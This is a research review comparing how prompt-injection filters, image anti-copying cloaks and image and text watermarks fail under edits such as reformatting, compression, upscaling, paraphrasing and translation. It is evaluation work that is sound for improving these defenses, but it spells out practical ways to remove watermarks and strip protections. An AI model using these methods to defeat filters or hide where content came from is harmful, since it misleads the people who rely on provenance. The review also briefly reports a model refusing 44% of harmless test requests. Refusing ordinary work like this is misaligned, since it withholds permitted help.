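Meta acknowledged the flaw and nine months later released a successor, announced in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* lists the changes. The new filter splits text into tokens differently to resist manipulated formatting. Meta also enlarged the training data, adding material from its own attacks on earlier versions, and changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. It dropped a separate label for embedded instructions, which had proved too broad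 to be useful, so the filter now classifies each prompt as either benign or malicious.

On Meta's benchmark, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5% for the larger of two new versions and to 88.7% for the smaller. Meta credits the new training objective for this gain. The card gives no detection rate for reformatted prompts, so it doesn't show how well the repair works against the edit that prompted it. Meta also warns there that attackers may still design ways around the filter. On its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to switch to the new version, and Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta itself uses the toolkit containing it.

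### What one case can prove

One counterexample refutes a claim that a defense survives a particular edit. Of these three cases, only Copilot's handling of whitespace clearly contradicts something the developer had said. The cases mainly show that a test was missing. A developer could have listed and tried each of these edits before release, since JPEG is among the most common image formats, programmers often rename variables, and people format text in many ways.

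Case reports are also easy to check and act on. Anyone with PhotoGuard's code can save a protected picture as a JPEG and look at the result. Meta changed its token splitting to handle the kind of edit Priyanshu had reported.

These cases don't show how common such failures are. The 450 prompts give a precise figure for one filter and one edit, but even 45,000 prompts would still test only one defense. Researchers also had reasons to look at these defenses and did not choose them at random, and the cases became well known because the attacks worked.

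One convincing example is enough to show that an attack works, but when an attack fails, the defense may be strong or the attacker may have chosen the wrong settings. Ruling out wrong settings takes many more attempts. Sandoval-Segura's team reported their failures with blur, rotation and flipping in the appendix of a paper whose title is about their success with JPEG. If JPEG had failed too, there would probably have been no paper.

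Even people with a motive to publicize failed attacks leave most of them out. Glaze's developers wrote that several groups tried to defeat the tool in its first three months and that several attempts had little effect, but they described only the two they considered most serious. They judged that the tool had withstood both. One attack smoothed the pictures repeatedly, and the evidence that it failed is again a set of example images.

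News coverage adds to the imbalance. The entry on Prompt-Guard-86M in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), draws on articles from five outlets over four days, although it records no actual harm. A filter that withstood the same formatting change would have been very unlikely to make the news.

Publishing successful attacks more often than failed ones can make defenses look weaker than they are. Suppose researchers attack 100 defenses and break 10. If they publish 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures, they publish 9 of each. Half of the reports then describe a broken defense, although the true rate is 10%. If the true rate were 50%, the same habits would produce 45 reports of broken defenses and 5 of intact ones. Readers can't calculate the true rate from the published cases without knowing how many attempts went unreported.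 Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing several defenses in advance, running the same edits on all of them and publishing every result.

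## Side-by-side re-tests of image protections

Since 2021, several teams have tested groups of image protections with the same procedure and published the edits that failed along with those that worked. They still tend to choose protections with public code, but readers can see which edits work on which protections. Readers can also check how much each protection achieved before any edits, which for some was very little.

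### Face cloaks and newer recognizers

*Fawkes* (2020), which introduced the face-protection program of that name, reported 100% success against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival program, criticized that test because the services had only 50 images to search. It also disputed that Fawkes's changes were invisible to people.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues compared the two programs on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user. The program perturbed 70% of that person's pictures, and the recognizer stored them alongside everyone else's. The recognizer then had to identify the person in the remaining, unaltered 30% by finding the most similar stored picture. The team repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates.

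The protections worked against an older recognizer, WebFace, which misidentified protected users 55 to 77% of the time and unprotected ones 8% of the time. After the team trained WebFace further on original and perturbed pictures of half the celebrities, it made no more mistakes with protected users than with the average user. The team also trained a separate model to spot perturbed pictures. It caught 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed, so a company could discard the flagged pictures and keep any unprotected ones.

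The original release of Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but it substantially raised the error rate of only one recognizer in the study, WebFace, the model its developers had optimized it against. An update in April 2021 raised the error rate of its new target to 100% and also worked against several other models, though not the newest. Updating didn't help people who had already posted pictures. When half of a user's pictures had the old perturbation and half had the new one, the recognizer targeted by the update was wrong only 6% of the time.

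These tests changed the recognizer, not the photographs, so they don't measure the effect of simple transformations, though users can't control either kind of change. Recognition may have been easier than in practice because the photographs were tidier than those a company would scrape and only one person at a time used protection. But the team counted only the recognizer's first guess, and police looking for a suspect might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

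### Twelve ways to make pictures unlearnable

Some perturbations are meant to make pictures useless for training any image classifier. They add a different faint pattern for each label, such as one for trucks and another for cats. The model learns the pattern instead of the object, then fails on pictures that lack it.

Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tested 12 of these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained a classifier on 50,000 protected pictures, with or without an edit, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 clean ones. Higher accuracy means weaker protection. These are seven of the results:

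| Protection | No edit | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| Error-Minimizing | 21.1% | 93.0% | 81.5% |
| Deep Confuse | 16.3% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 8.2% | 9.1% | 83.9% |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 3.9% | 3.6% | 84.4% |
| NTGA | 42.5% | 74.3% | 69.5% |
| TensorClog | 88.7% | 79.8% | 85.3% |

Converting images to grayscale removed some protections almost completely and had no effect on others. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to the stand-in model used to compute the perturbation. A barely trained stand-in produces broad patches of color, which disappear in grayscale, while a fully trained one produces fine texture, which JPEG compression discards. They confirmed this by computing perturbations at successive stages of training, and the patterns became finer as training progressed.

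JPEG compression raised accuracy to at least 79% for 11 of the 12 methods, close to the 85.4% reached on unprotected pictures compressed the same way. The compression was very heavy, at about quality 10, and milder settings worked less well. The objection that Sandoval-Segura's team raised to such low settings is weaker here, because a classifier can still tell a truck from a cat in a badly compressed picture. However, the compression lowers the trained model's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

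The count of 12 is slightly generous because it includes TensorClog, which hardly protected anything at the strength tested, as others had already reported, and so left little for compression to undo. Recovery was less complete on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where clean training gave 62.0% accuracy, a method based on synthetic patterns reduced accuracy to 26.3%, and neither grayscale nor JPEG raised it above 32%. For another method, Robust Error-Minimizing, grayscale raised accuracy from 11.1% to 44.7%, but JPEG raised it only to 18.2%.

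A more basic weakness is that these methods need nearly all of the training data to be protected. When Liu's team protected 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and left the rest clean, accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points on average, even with no transformation applied to remove the protection.

The team also tried to repair Error-Minimizing by including the edits in its optimization. A version prepared for grayscale still worked against grayscale, with accuracy at 16.6%, but JPEG raised accuracy to 76.7%. The version prepared for JPEG failed against JPEG, with accuracy at 83.1%. A version prepared for both was weaker, allowing 48.9% accuracy before any edit and 69.5% after JPEG. Liu and colleagues still expect that a better design could withstand their edits.

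### Perturbations hardened in advance

In a 2023 study of protections against Stable Diffusion, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on an image generator. They used AdvDM, a perturbation meant to stop the model from learning a face or a painter's style. They fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on a few pictures of each person or by each artist, then had it generate 100 new ones. Before fine-tuning, they compressed some of the protected pictures as JPEGs at a setting of 40 or blurred them moderately. They also made a hardened version of AdvDM using Expectation over Transformation, which optimizes a perturbation over many random edits.

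The scores below are Fréchet Inception distances (FID), which measure how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. A high score means the protection worked.

| Training pictures | Faces | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 119.8 | 201.9 |
| Protected | 424.7 | 251.1 |
| Protected, then JPEG | 129.8 | 210.5 |
| Hardened, then JPEG | 137.1 | 222.3 |
| Protected, then blur | 119.2 | 218.2 |
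| Hardened, then blur | 126.1 | 221.3 |

On faces, protection had added about 305 points to the FID. After JPEG compression, 10 of those points remained, or 17 with hardening. The defense appears to do better on paintings, where hardening raised the share of added points that survived JPEG from about 17% to 41%. But protection had added only 49 points there, and FID is unreliable for small sets of pictures. Pleimling and colleagues avoided it for that reason in a test with 500 pictures.

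The JPEG rows are not quite a fair test of hardening, because Zhao and colleagues describe optimizing over color changes and Gaussian blur and do not mention JPEG. Blur still removed nearly all of the protection from the faces, even though it was one of the edits they optimized over. That result is stronger evidence against the method, at least in the form this team used.

In their study, the protections' effectiveness also depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the user's words into numbers, and a person fine-tuning the model can train this part or leave it alone. When the text encoder was trained, AdvDM kept recognizable faces out of all the generated pictures. When it was left alone, only 26% of the pictures lacked a recognizable face, compared with 7% for unprotected photographs. For Anti-DreamBooth, another protection, the share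 fell from 96% to 18%. Someone could make this choice for reasons unrelated to the protection.

### Copying an artist's style

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the most careful of these comparisons, relied on human judges to test Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze and Mist perturb a picture so that the image model's encoder encodes its style incorrectly. Anti-DreamBooth interferes with the part of the model that learns to remove noise.

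The team chose five historical and five contemporary artists and protected 18 pictures by each, using the strongest settings. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and, separately, on unprotected pictures by the same artists, then generated images from each version for ten prompts per artist. Five annotators saw each pair of results and chose the one with better quality. In a separate study, five annotators chose the one closer to the artist's style. This gave 50 votes per artist on each question for every combination of protection and copying method.

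The success rate is the share of votes for the copy made from protected art. At 50%, annotators could not tell which copy came from protected art. A rate near 0% means the protection almost always made the copy worse.

Before fine-tuning, the team treated the protected pictures in several ways. Adding random noise is a one-step edit. DiffPure adds noise, then uses an image model to remove it. Noisy upscaling adds noise, then uses a model built to enlarge pictures and sharpen their detail. IMPRESS++ is more complicated and needs access to the image model's inner workings. The table gives average success rates, first for quality, then for style.

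| Treatment | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% / 21.8% | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% |
| Added noise | 20.6% / 31.2% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 26.6% / 31.0% | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2% / 28.6% | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0% / 44.0% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% |

Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median success rate above 40% against each tool when the team combined the results for quality and style. It worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). That matters because Glaze's developers had argued that an earlier attack succeeded mainly with famous painters whose work the image model had already been trained on.

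Glaze's developers had tested a slightly different, weaker version of this method and considered it harmless. They compressed protected pictures with JPEG and then ran the upscaling model. Hönig and colleagues found that this model magnifies the marks left by JPEG. But the model is good at removing random noise because its training pictures contained it, so replacing the compression with added noise was enough to break the protection. Mist's developers had likewise tested a weak form of DiffPure, using an old, low-resolution model.

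Glaze lost much of its effect even when the protected art was not edited. Hönig's team fine-tuned on that art with a standard script and reports that annotators preferred the resulting images to those made from unprotected art about 30% of the time. The original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. Its judges found that copying succeeded in 6% of cases with protected art and failed in 4% with unprotected art, and an image made from protected art should be preferred only if its copying succeeded or the other image's failed.

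The 30% and 10% figures come from different questions put to different judges, so the script may not explain the whole gap. But the script that Glaze's developers shared used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper specifies version 2.1. It copied styles noticeably worse than the other script, even from unprotected pictures, which makes it easier for a protection to appear effective.

Hönig and colleagues go further and conclude that their best methods give results indistinguishable from copying unprotected art. This overstates the result for any single method, since at 40% the annotators still preferred the unprotected source three times out of five. The conclusion depends on a "best-of-4" score, which uses the most successful of the four treatments for each image and ranges from 51% to 62%. Selecting the best treatment inflates the score. If all four treatments matched unprotected art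 and every vote were a coin flip, the treatment with the most votes out of five would average about 72%. A score just above 50% is therefore weaker evidence of equality than it appears. It does show what a patient forger could achieve by making four versions and keeping the best.

Averages also hide large differences between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 56% for quality with Edward Hopper's paintings and 12% with those of one contemporary artist. The treatments generally did worst with artists whom the model copied poorly even from unprotected pictures. None of the tools lets artists check which group they are in.

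The annotators were online workers. Hönig's team tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits. The team argues that ordinary viewers are also the customers a forger might win over. This is reasonable for commercial harm, but ordinary viewers' judgments are weaker evidence of whether trained viewers would accept the copies.

### Whether imperfect protection is worth releasing

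Hönig's team told the tools' developers about their results before publishing. Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1.1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. They released version 2.1 with short-term changes to counter noisy upscaling.

Their technical objection is that noisy upscaling damages the art. It replaces many original pixels with a model's guesses, so removing more of the protection also removes more of the artist's detail. They consider the damage worst for faces and for textured or high-contrast work, and accept that art with smooth, flat colors is more exposed. They supported this objection and the claims for version 2.1 with sample pictures, not a user study. In an update, they acknowledged that the attackers' own code produced better pictures than the version they had first tested.

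The user study's results already reflect most of this damage. Annotators compared finished copies, so any lost detail should have lowered the success rate, which still reached about 40% for Glaze. The objection may hold for particular artists, since some had far lower success rates. Hönig and colleagues also tried noisy upscaling on Glaze 2.0 and a second version of Mist and found both protections ineffective, but they used one cartoon-style artist and example images. The Glaze developers say the attack works best on that kind of art.

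The larger disagreement is about what to do with a protection that someone will probably break. Glaze's developers compare it to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they can't guarantee future protection. They point out that artists suffer harm every day. They also say most artists understand that the contest between protections and attacks is continuing, and will protect their pictures again as updates appear. They think Hönig's team underestimates artists' resilience.

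Hönig and colleagues answer that version 2.1 does not protect art that people have already downloaded, and that later attacks can also target version 2.1. The comparison with antivirus software fails here because an antivirus update protects the same computer that was previously exposed. Hönig and colleagues also argue that a tool can leave artists worse off by persuading them to publish work they would otherwise have kept private. Radiya-Dixit's team makes the same argument about private people who post photographs only because they trust Fawkes.

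Both sides can be right about different artists. An illustrator who has to show a portfolio to find work will publish with or without Glaze. Using the tool takes some time and adds some visible noise, but it hinders any forger who doesn't try to remove the protection. Without that step, copies from Mist-protected art won only 9% of the votes on quality. An artist who would otherwise have stayed offline has much more to lose if the protection fails. Neither team offers data on how many artists are in each position, or on how many forgers try to remove the protection.

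Glaze and its companion tool NightShade had almost nine million downloads between them when the University of Cambridge announced the tailored attack LightShed. The case for releasing an imperfect tool is strongest when its users know the failure rate. Glaze's developers say they try to be open about risks, but warning artists that the tool may one day fail is different from telling them that a free upscaling model already does most of what a forger needs to defeat it.

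### Compression followed by resizing

In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied changes that happen when people share pictures, unlike noisy upscaling, which requires some intent. They applied eight protections to 100 portraits, then compressed the images as JPEGs at quality 75, halved their size, or did both in that order.

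Four of the protections are meant to stop image editing, such as adding sunglasses to a face. The other four, including PhotoGuard and Mist, were tested against a model that turns a portrait into a video of the person talking. The table shows how closely the model's output matched what it produced from the unprotected portrait, on the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical. A rising number means the protection is failing.

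| Protection | Protected only | JPEG | Half size | JPEG, then half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Against editing* | | | | |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| DF-RAP | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.853 | 0.881 |
| FaceShield | 0.871 | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
| FaceLock | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| *Against talking video* | | | | |
| AdvDM(-) | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| Mist | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.628 | 0.649 |
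| PhotoGuard | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Silencer-I | 0.469 | 0.605 | 0.670 | 0.697 |

DF-RAP is the clearest failure. Its designers built it to survive the compression that social networks apply, but not resizing, which is also common when pictures are shared. It kept part of its effect under JPEG compression alone, but compression followed by resizing raised its score from 0.513 to 0.881.

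In Sun and colleagues' results, resizing seems to matter more than applying edits in sequence, which is the danger they emphasize. Halving the picture alone took DF-RAP to 0.853, and compressing it first added little. For FaceLock, the two edits together damaged the protection slightly less than resizing alone. Testing each edit separately would have exposed most of these weaknesses, provided that the tests included resizing.

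The scores for FaceShield and FaceLock changed little, but for different reasons. FaceShield started at an SSIM of 0.871, so by this measure edits of protected portraits already looked much like edits of unprotected ones, which left hardly any protection to lose. FaceShield may still disguise who the person is, which SSIM measures poorly. FaceLock had a large effect at the start and kept most of it.

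It is hard to say how close to failure a score of 0.60 or 0.70 is, because the study did not run the same edits on the unprotected portraits. Shrinking an unprotected portrait would also change the model's output, so the score would stay below 1 even if shrinking removed the perturbation completely. Testing the unprotected portraits would have shown the highest score that each protection could reach.

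Sun's team also tested a more involved purification method. They compressed and shrank the portraits, then restored the faces with free sharpening models, blending in a little of the protected picture to keep its detail. This took about 1.3 seconds per picture, compared with 17 for DiffPure, and raised FaceLock's score from 0.520 to 0.712. FaceLock's resistance to ordinary sharing is therefore weak evidence that it would resist someone using an off-the-shelf model.

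### One image model against six schemes

Pleimling and colleagues extended this kind of test beyond protections against copying and editing to include watermarks. They gave each picture to an off-the-shelf image model with a short instruction to remove noise, and changed nothing else to suit the scheme. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, four on their own and two in comparisons with other researchers' specialized attacks. They chose work with strong published results, public code and a range of purposes. Six of the eight schemes and attacks date from 2025.

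UnGANable, the deepfake protection, did badly. The best image model, Stable Diffusion 3, recovered a matching face from 78% of the protected pictures. Plain smoothing recovered one from 63%, more than the 48% for DiffPure, a purification method that many papers treat as the standard threat.

The same smoothing had no effect on PRC, a watermark that the image model builds into a picture while generating it. The table shows how often the detector still found the watermark for PRC and three other schemes. FLUX is an open image model. All four watermarks were detectable in every untreated picture. The schemes' false-alarm thresholds differ, so the rows can't be ranked.

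| Scheme | After FLUX | After another treatment |
|---|---|---|
| PRC | 25.8% | 100% (smoothing) |
| VINE | 87.8% | 6.6% (0.7% crop, then resizing) |
| SIREN | 1.6% | 59.1% (image-compression network) |
| Tree-Ring | 79.1% | 68.1% (OpenAI's image model) |

SIREN marks an artist's pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them will reproduce the mark in its output, which would give the artist evidence of the copying. Its designers had named the image-compression network as the most effective attack they knew of, but FLUX was far more effective.

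VINE shows most clearly why a single edit is not enough to judge a scheme. Its designers put the mark into the coarse patterns of the picture because image models mostly redraw the fine ones. This helped the mark survive every regeneration method in the study reasonably well, and VINE would have ranked as the most robust scheme if the study had tested only image models. But the tiny crop almost erased the mark.

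Some of the headline figures make the attack look stronger than it is, because the team tried eight wordings of the instruction and reported the best for each scheme. On UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 3's success rate ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the wording, with an average of 69%. Someone making a deepfake can see whether the face came out right and try again, but someone removing a watermark usually can't run the detector, and so wouldn't know which wording had worked.

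The evidence on Mist is also incomplete. After FLUX treated 19 protected Van Gogh paintings, an automatic classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 74.6% of the imitations, up from 1.3% without treatment. INSIGHT, an attack designed for such protections, reached 48.2%. But Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1% of the imitations after FLUX. The main results include no figure for imitations of unprotected paintings, so a reader can't tell how much of the style the treatments restored.

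Pleimling's team then tried to strengthen two of the schemes by including an image model in the optimization, so that the perturbation would survive it. For UnGANable, the new perturbation protected about three of 17 pictures that the attack had already defeated. For SIREN, detection after the attack still fell from 99% to zero. Both optimizations stopped improving early, the same difficulty that Liu's and Zhao's teams had met with simpler edits. However, two attempts by the attackers themselves are not a thorough search for a defense.

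Tree-Ring, a watermark that alters a picture's content, again resisted removal better than most. It was still detectable in about two-thirds of the images after the attack with OpenAI's model. When up to 10% of each image was also cropped, detection fell to 56% after OpenAI's model and to 18% after a specialized attack called UnMarker. Without the crop, at least one UnMarker variant had left detection at 95.6%, so most of the drop in that case came from cropping.

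## Removal tests on text and image watermarks

Watermarks are easier to make durable than image protections, because a detector with the key needs only enough of the pattern to survive, whereas a protection has to disturb whatever model someone later uses on the picture. Removal tests have therefore given mixed results. For text, the outcome depends mainly on how long the passage is and how thoroughly someone rewords it. For images, it depends on the scheme, and several recent ones survive even an AI edit that changes what the picture shows.

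### The green-list method

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a text watermark that later studies have tested heavily. Before the language model picks each token, software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a fixed share γ of green tokens and a remainder of red ones. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. This makes the model more likely to pick a green token when several words would fit, but has almost no effect when only one does, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

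To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the language model. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, it computes

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the average for unmarked text, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation. If the detector flags texts with a z above 4, it wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

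One sample passage in the paper has 36 tokens, with γ set to 0.25. Unmarked text of that length would contain about 9 green tokens, but the sample contains 28. Its z-score is (28 − 9)/√6.75, or about 7.3 (7.4 in the paper).

If someone replaces 18 of the 36 tokens without knowing the lists, each new token will be green about a quarter of the time. Each replacement also changes the list for the next token, so an unchanged token that follows a replaced one has the same one-in-four chance of being green. The damage to the watermark therefore depends on where the replacements fall.

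| Change to the passage | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 7.3 |
| The second half replaced as a block | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Half the tokens replaced at random | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Every second token replaced | 9 | 0 |

In the random case, about 9 tokens are unchanged and follow an unchanged token. At the original rate, 7 of them are green, and nearly 7 of the other 27 are green by chance. All three edits bring z below 4, but a detector that scored only the untouched half of the block-edited passage would get a z of 5.2 and detect the watermark.

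Length makes a large difference because z grows with the square root of T. If a longer passage had the same share of green tokens and someone replaced half its tokens at random, z would reach 4 at about 170 tokens and 5.3 at 300. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a harsher attack, in which someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the way that lowers z most. In a strict version of the scheme that never uses red tokens, z would still be 6.3.

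The green-list watermark is vulnerable to scattered edits because it ties each list to the previous token. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) instead generate the text from a secret sequence of random numbers, and their detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the sequence. With two of their three models, they could detect the watermark in 35 tokens after random edits to 40 to 50% of them, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The green-list passage with half its tokens replaced at random would go undetected at that false-positive rate. But the third model, which was trained to follow instructions, gave more predictable responses. Their median length was about 100 tokens, and only a quarter of them were detectable.

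### Paraphrase and translation

Random replacement only roughly approximates rewording, which also changes word order and sentence structure. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the green-list method on 1,000 watermarked continuations of news articles, each about 300 tokens long, and 1,000 human passages. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified 99.8% of the watermarked passages. After one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, it identified 80.7%. After one round with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small general chat model, it identified 54.6%. The detection rate fell below 50% in every setting after two rounds, and they report a rate below 20% after five.

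People also rated how well the paraphrases preserved the content. After one round with the chat model, 92% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 70% for DIPPER. The chat model scored higher even though it also damaged the watermark more. After five rounds, the figures fell to 80% for the chat model and 61% for DIPPER.

An attacker with access to the detector can evade it more often by keeping the lowest-scoring paraphrase of each passage. In a test with a smaller language model, this reduced the detection rate to 4.0%.

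The human passages in this experiment were not paraphrased. That matters less for a watermark detector than for an ordinary detector, where it would be a serious flaw. A paraphraser without the watermark key should not favor green tokens, so reworded human text should still contain them at close to the chance rate.

Kirchenbauer's team replied that a watermark can still be detected after paraphrasing if the text is long enough. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), they had people paraphrase watermarked text and found that about 800 tokens were enough to detect the watermark in almost every writer's version. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues also found in 2023 that watermark detection withstood paraphrasing better than existing detectors that work without a key.

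Both teams can be right, because they tested different lengths and different paraphrasers. Extra length only helps if the reworded text still has more green tokens than chance would produce. With γ at 0.25, a text in which 30% of tokens are still green needs about 1,200 tokens to reach a z of 4. If only 26% are green, it needs about 30,000. Human paraphrasers apparently left enough of the original wording for a long essay to be detected, but this doesn't show that five rounds of paraphrasing by a language model would. Sadasivan's team found that after repeated paraphrasing, detection was no better than guessing on passages of 50 or 100 tokens, so the method offers little for product reviews or social media posts that someone has deliberately reworded.

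Translation replaces every token in a text. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) measured three text watermarks, including the green-list method, on 200-token responses before and after translation. All three became much weaker, even SIR, which held up best and aims to give texts with the same meaning similar word preferences. The correlation between a mark's strength before and after translation was generally below 0.3, and related languages did no better than distant ones.

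A person who uses a commercial chatbot to reword or translate watermarked text may replace one watermark with another. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. As more companies watermark their output, more of the easiest paraphrasing tools to use will add watermarks. But someone running an open model on their own computer can skip the watermarking step.

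### SynthID-Text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It uses a keyed tournament between candidate tokens instead of a green list, and the outcome depends on several preceding tokens. Anthropic has not disclosed how many. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) used four in experiments on an open model.

When the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its mark only if it and those four tokens are unchanged. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, about 59% of positions keep their mark. If the editor replaces half, only about 3% do, compared with a quarter under the green-list method. This fits Anthropic's statement that light editing will probably leave some of the watermark, while a complete rewrite removes it.

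That statement is still the main evidence about removing Claude's mark, since no outside removal test seems to have appeared. Desyatirikov had no access to the detector and studied a different question, whether someone without the key can tell that a model uses a watermark. A published test for this worked on a marked local model but found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. Further experiments on the local model showed how this could happen. SynthID-Text stops marking when a sequence of tokens repeats, and if the software also counts sequences in the user's prompt, the mark disappears from the text the test checks.

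Desyatirikov then had models write out a 40-digit number and pick one of four fruits. For Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 0.57 depending on the number's last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also shifted by about the same amount. The best evidence for a watermark came later, when Anthropic added marks to the other two models and one of them developed a shift like Fable's, without any refusals.

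Anthropic's detector for watermarks in Claude's text is in private preview. Restricting access makes removal harder, because a person rewording the text can't tell when the mark is gone or pick the lowest-scoring of several paraphrases. It also makes Anthropic's claims harder to check, though independent researchers can apply for access.

Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, or two similar settings. This takes less effort than any of the edits above, though it is not a transformation of the text because the user changes the setting before the text is generated.

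### Marks added afterwards and marks built in

Designers can add a watermark to a finished image or build it in during generation. StegaStamp makes slight changes to a finished image that encode a message, and it works on photographs as well as AI images. Tree-Ring can mark an image only during generation. Diffusion models, a common type of image model, start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image. Tree-Ring hides a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of that starting noise. Its detector runs the process backward to estimate the noise and checks for the rings.

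A built-in mark affects the content of the picture, so an edit that preserves the content is more likely to preserve the mark. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, that marks added afterwards are more vulnerable to geometric changes because they have no connection to how the model made the picture. ZoDiac falls between the two types. It takes a finished picture, finds starting noise that would reproduce it, and puts its mark in that noise.

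Newer schemes alter more than the noise. In *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also adjust the first few generation steps. They report 98.43% accuracy in confirming ownership across 12 attacks, but they were testing their own scheme. PRC also appeared to resist regeneration until Pleimling's team tested it.

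### Ranking edits by the damage they do

An attacker needs to remove the watermark without ruining the picture, so the 2024 benchmark *WAVES* ranked edits both by how much they damaged the watermark and by how much they damaged the picture. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) reports that *WAVES* covered 26 attack variants and that regeneration was among the most effective. A survey by Cao and colleagues similarly found that many schemes withstand basic distortions such as compression but not stronger attacks.

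Two benchmarks from 2026 test changes that *WAVES* did not emphasize. In *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) used AI models to edit watermarked pictures, for instance by swapping an object or changing the style, without trying to remove the watermark. They tested eight schemes that hide the watermark in the starting noise against five editing methods, then separately applied seven further distortions, including JPEG compression and blur. Bulychev's team added a second watermark to pictures that already had one. The table gives detection rates at a nominal 1% false-positive rate, and its two middle columns show the range across editing methods.

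| Watermark | After an AI edit | After an AI edit and one distortion | After the most damaging second watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% | Near 0% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% | 50% or more |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% | Not tested |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% | Not tested |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | Over 99% | Not tested |
| RoSteALS | Not tested | Not tested | 50% or more |
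| Stable Signature, StegaStamp, Pixel Seal, Video Seal | Not tested | Not tested | Near 0% |

In this benchmark, the four schemes in the fifth row survived an off-the-shelf AI edit followed by compression or blur, so an upload or a screenshot is unlikely to remove them. Lee and Cho designed HSQR and HSTR themselves, which is a reason for caution, but the other three schemes in that row did equally well.

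In earlier comparisons, Tree-Ring resisted regeneration better than most watermarks, but many of the others were added to finished images. Compared with newer schemes that also use the starting noise, it ranks last by a wide margin.

The PRC results are harder to interpret. PRC survived nearly every edit here, but Pleimling's team detected it in only 26% of pictures after asking FLUX to remove noise. Lee and Cho also used FLUX in one of their editing methods, so the choice of model alone can't explain the gap. Cleaning up the whole picture may disturb the watermark more than changing one object, and the two teams may have used different detection thresholds. Either way, a watermark that survives ordinary AI editing can still fail when someone uses a similar model to remove it.

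A detection rate of 100% can also hide a mark that is getting weaker. Lee and Cho therefore measured the gap between the detector's scores on marked and unmarked pictures:

d′ = (μₘ − μᵤ) / √((σₘ² + σᵤ²)/2)

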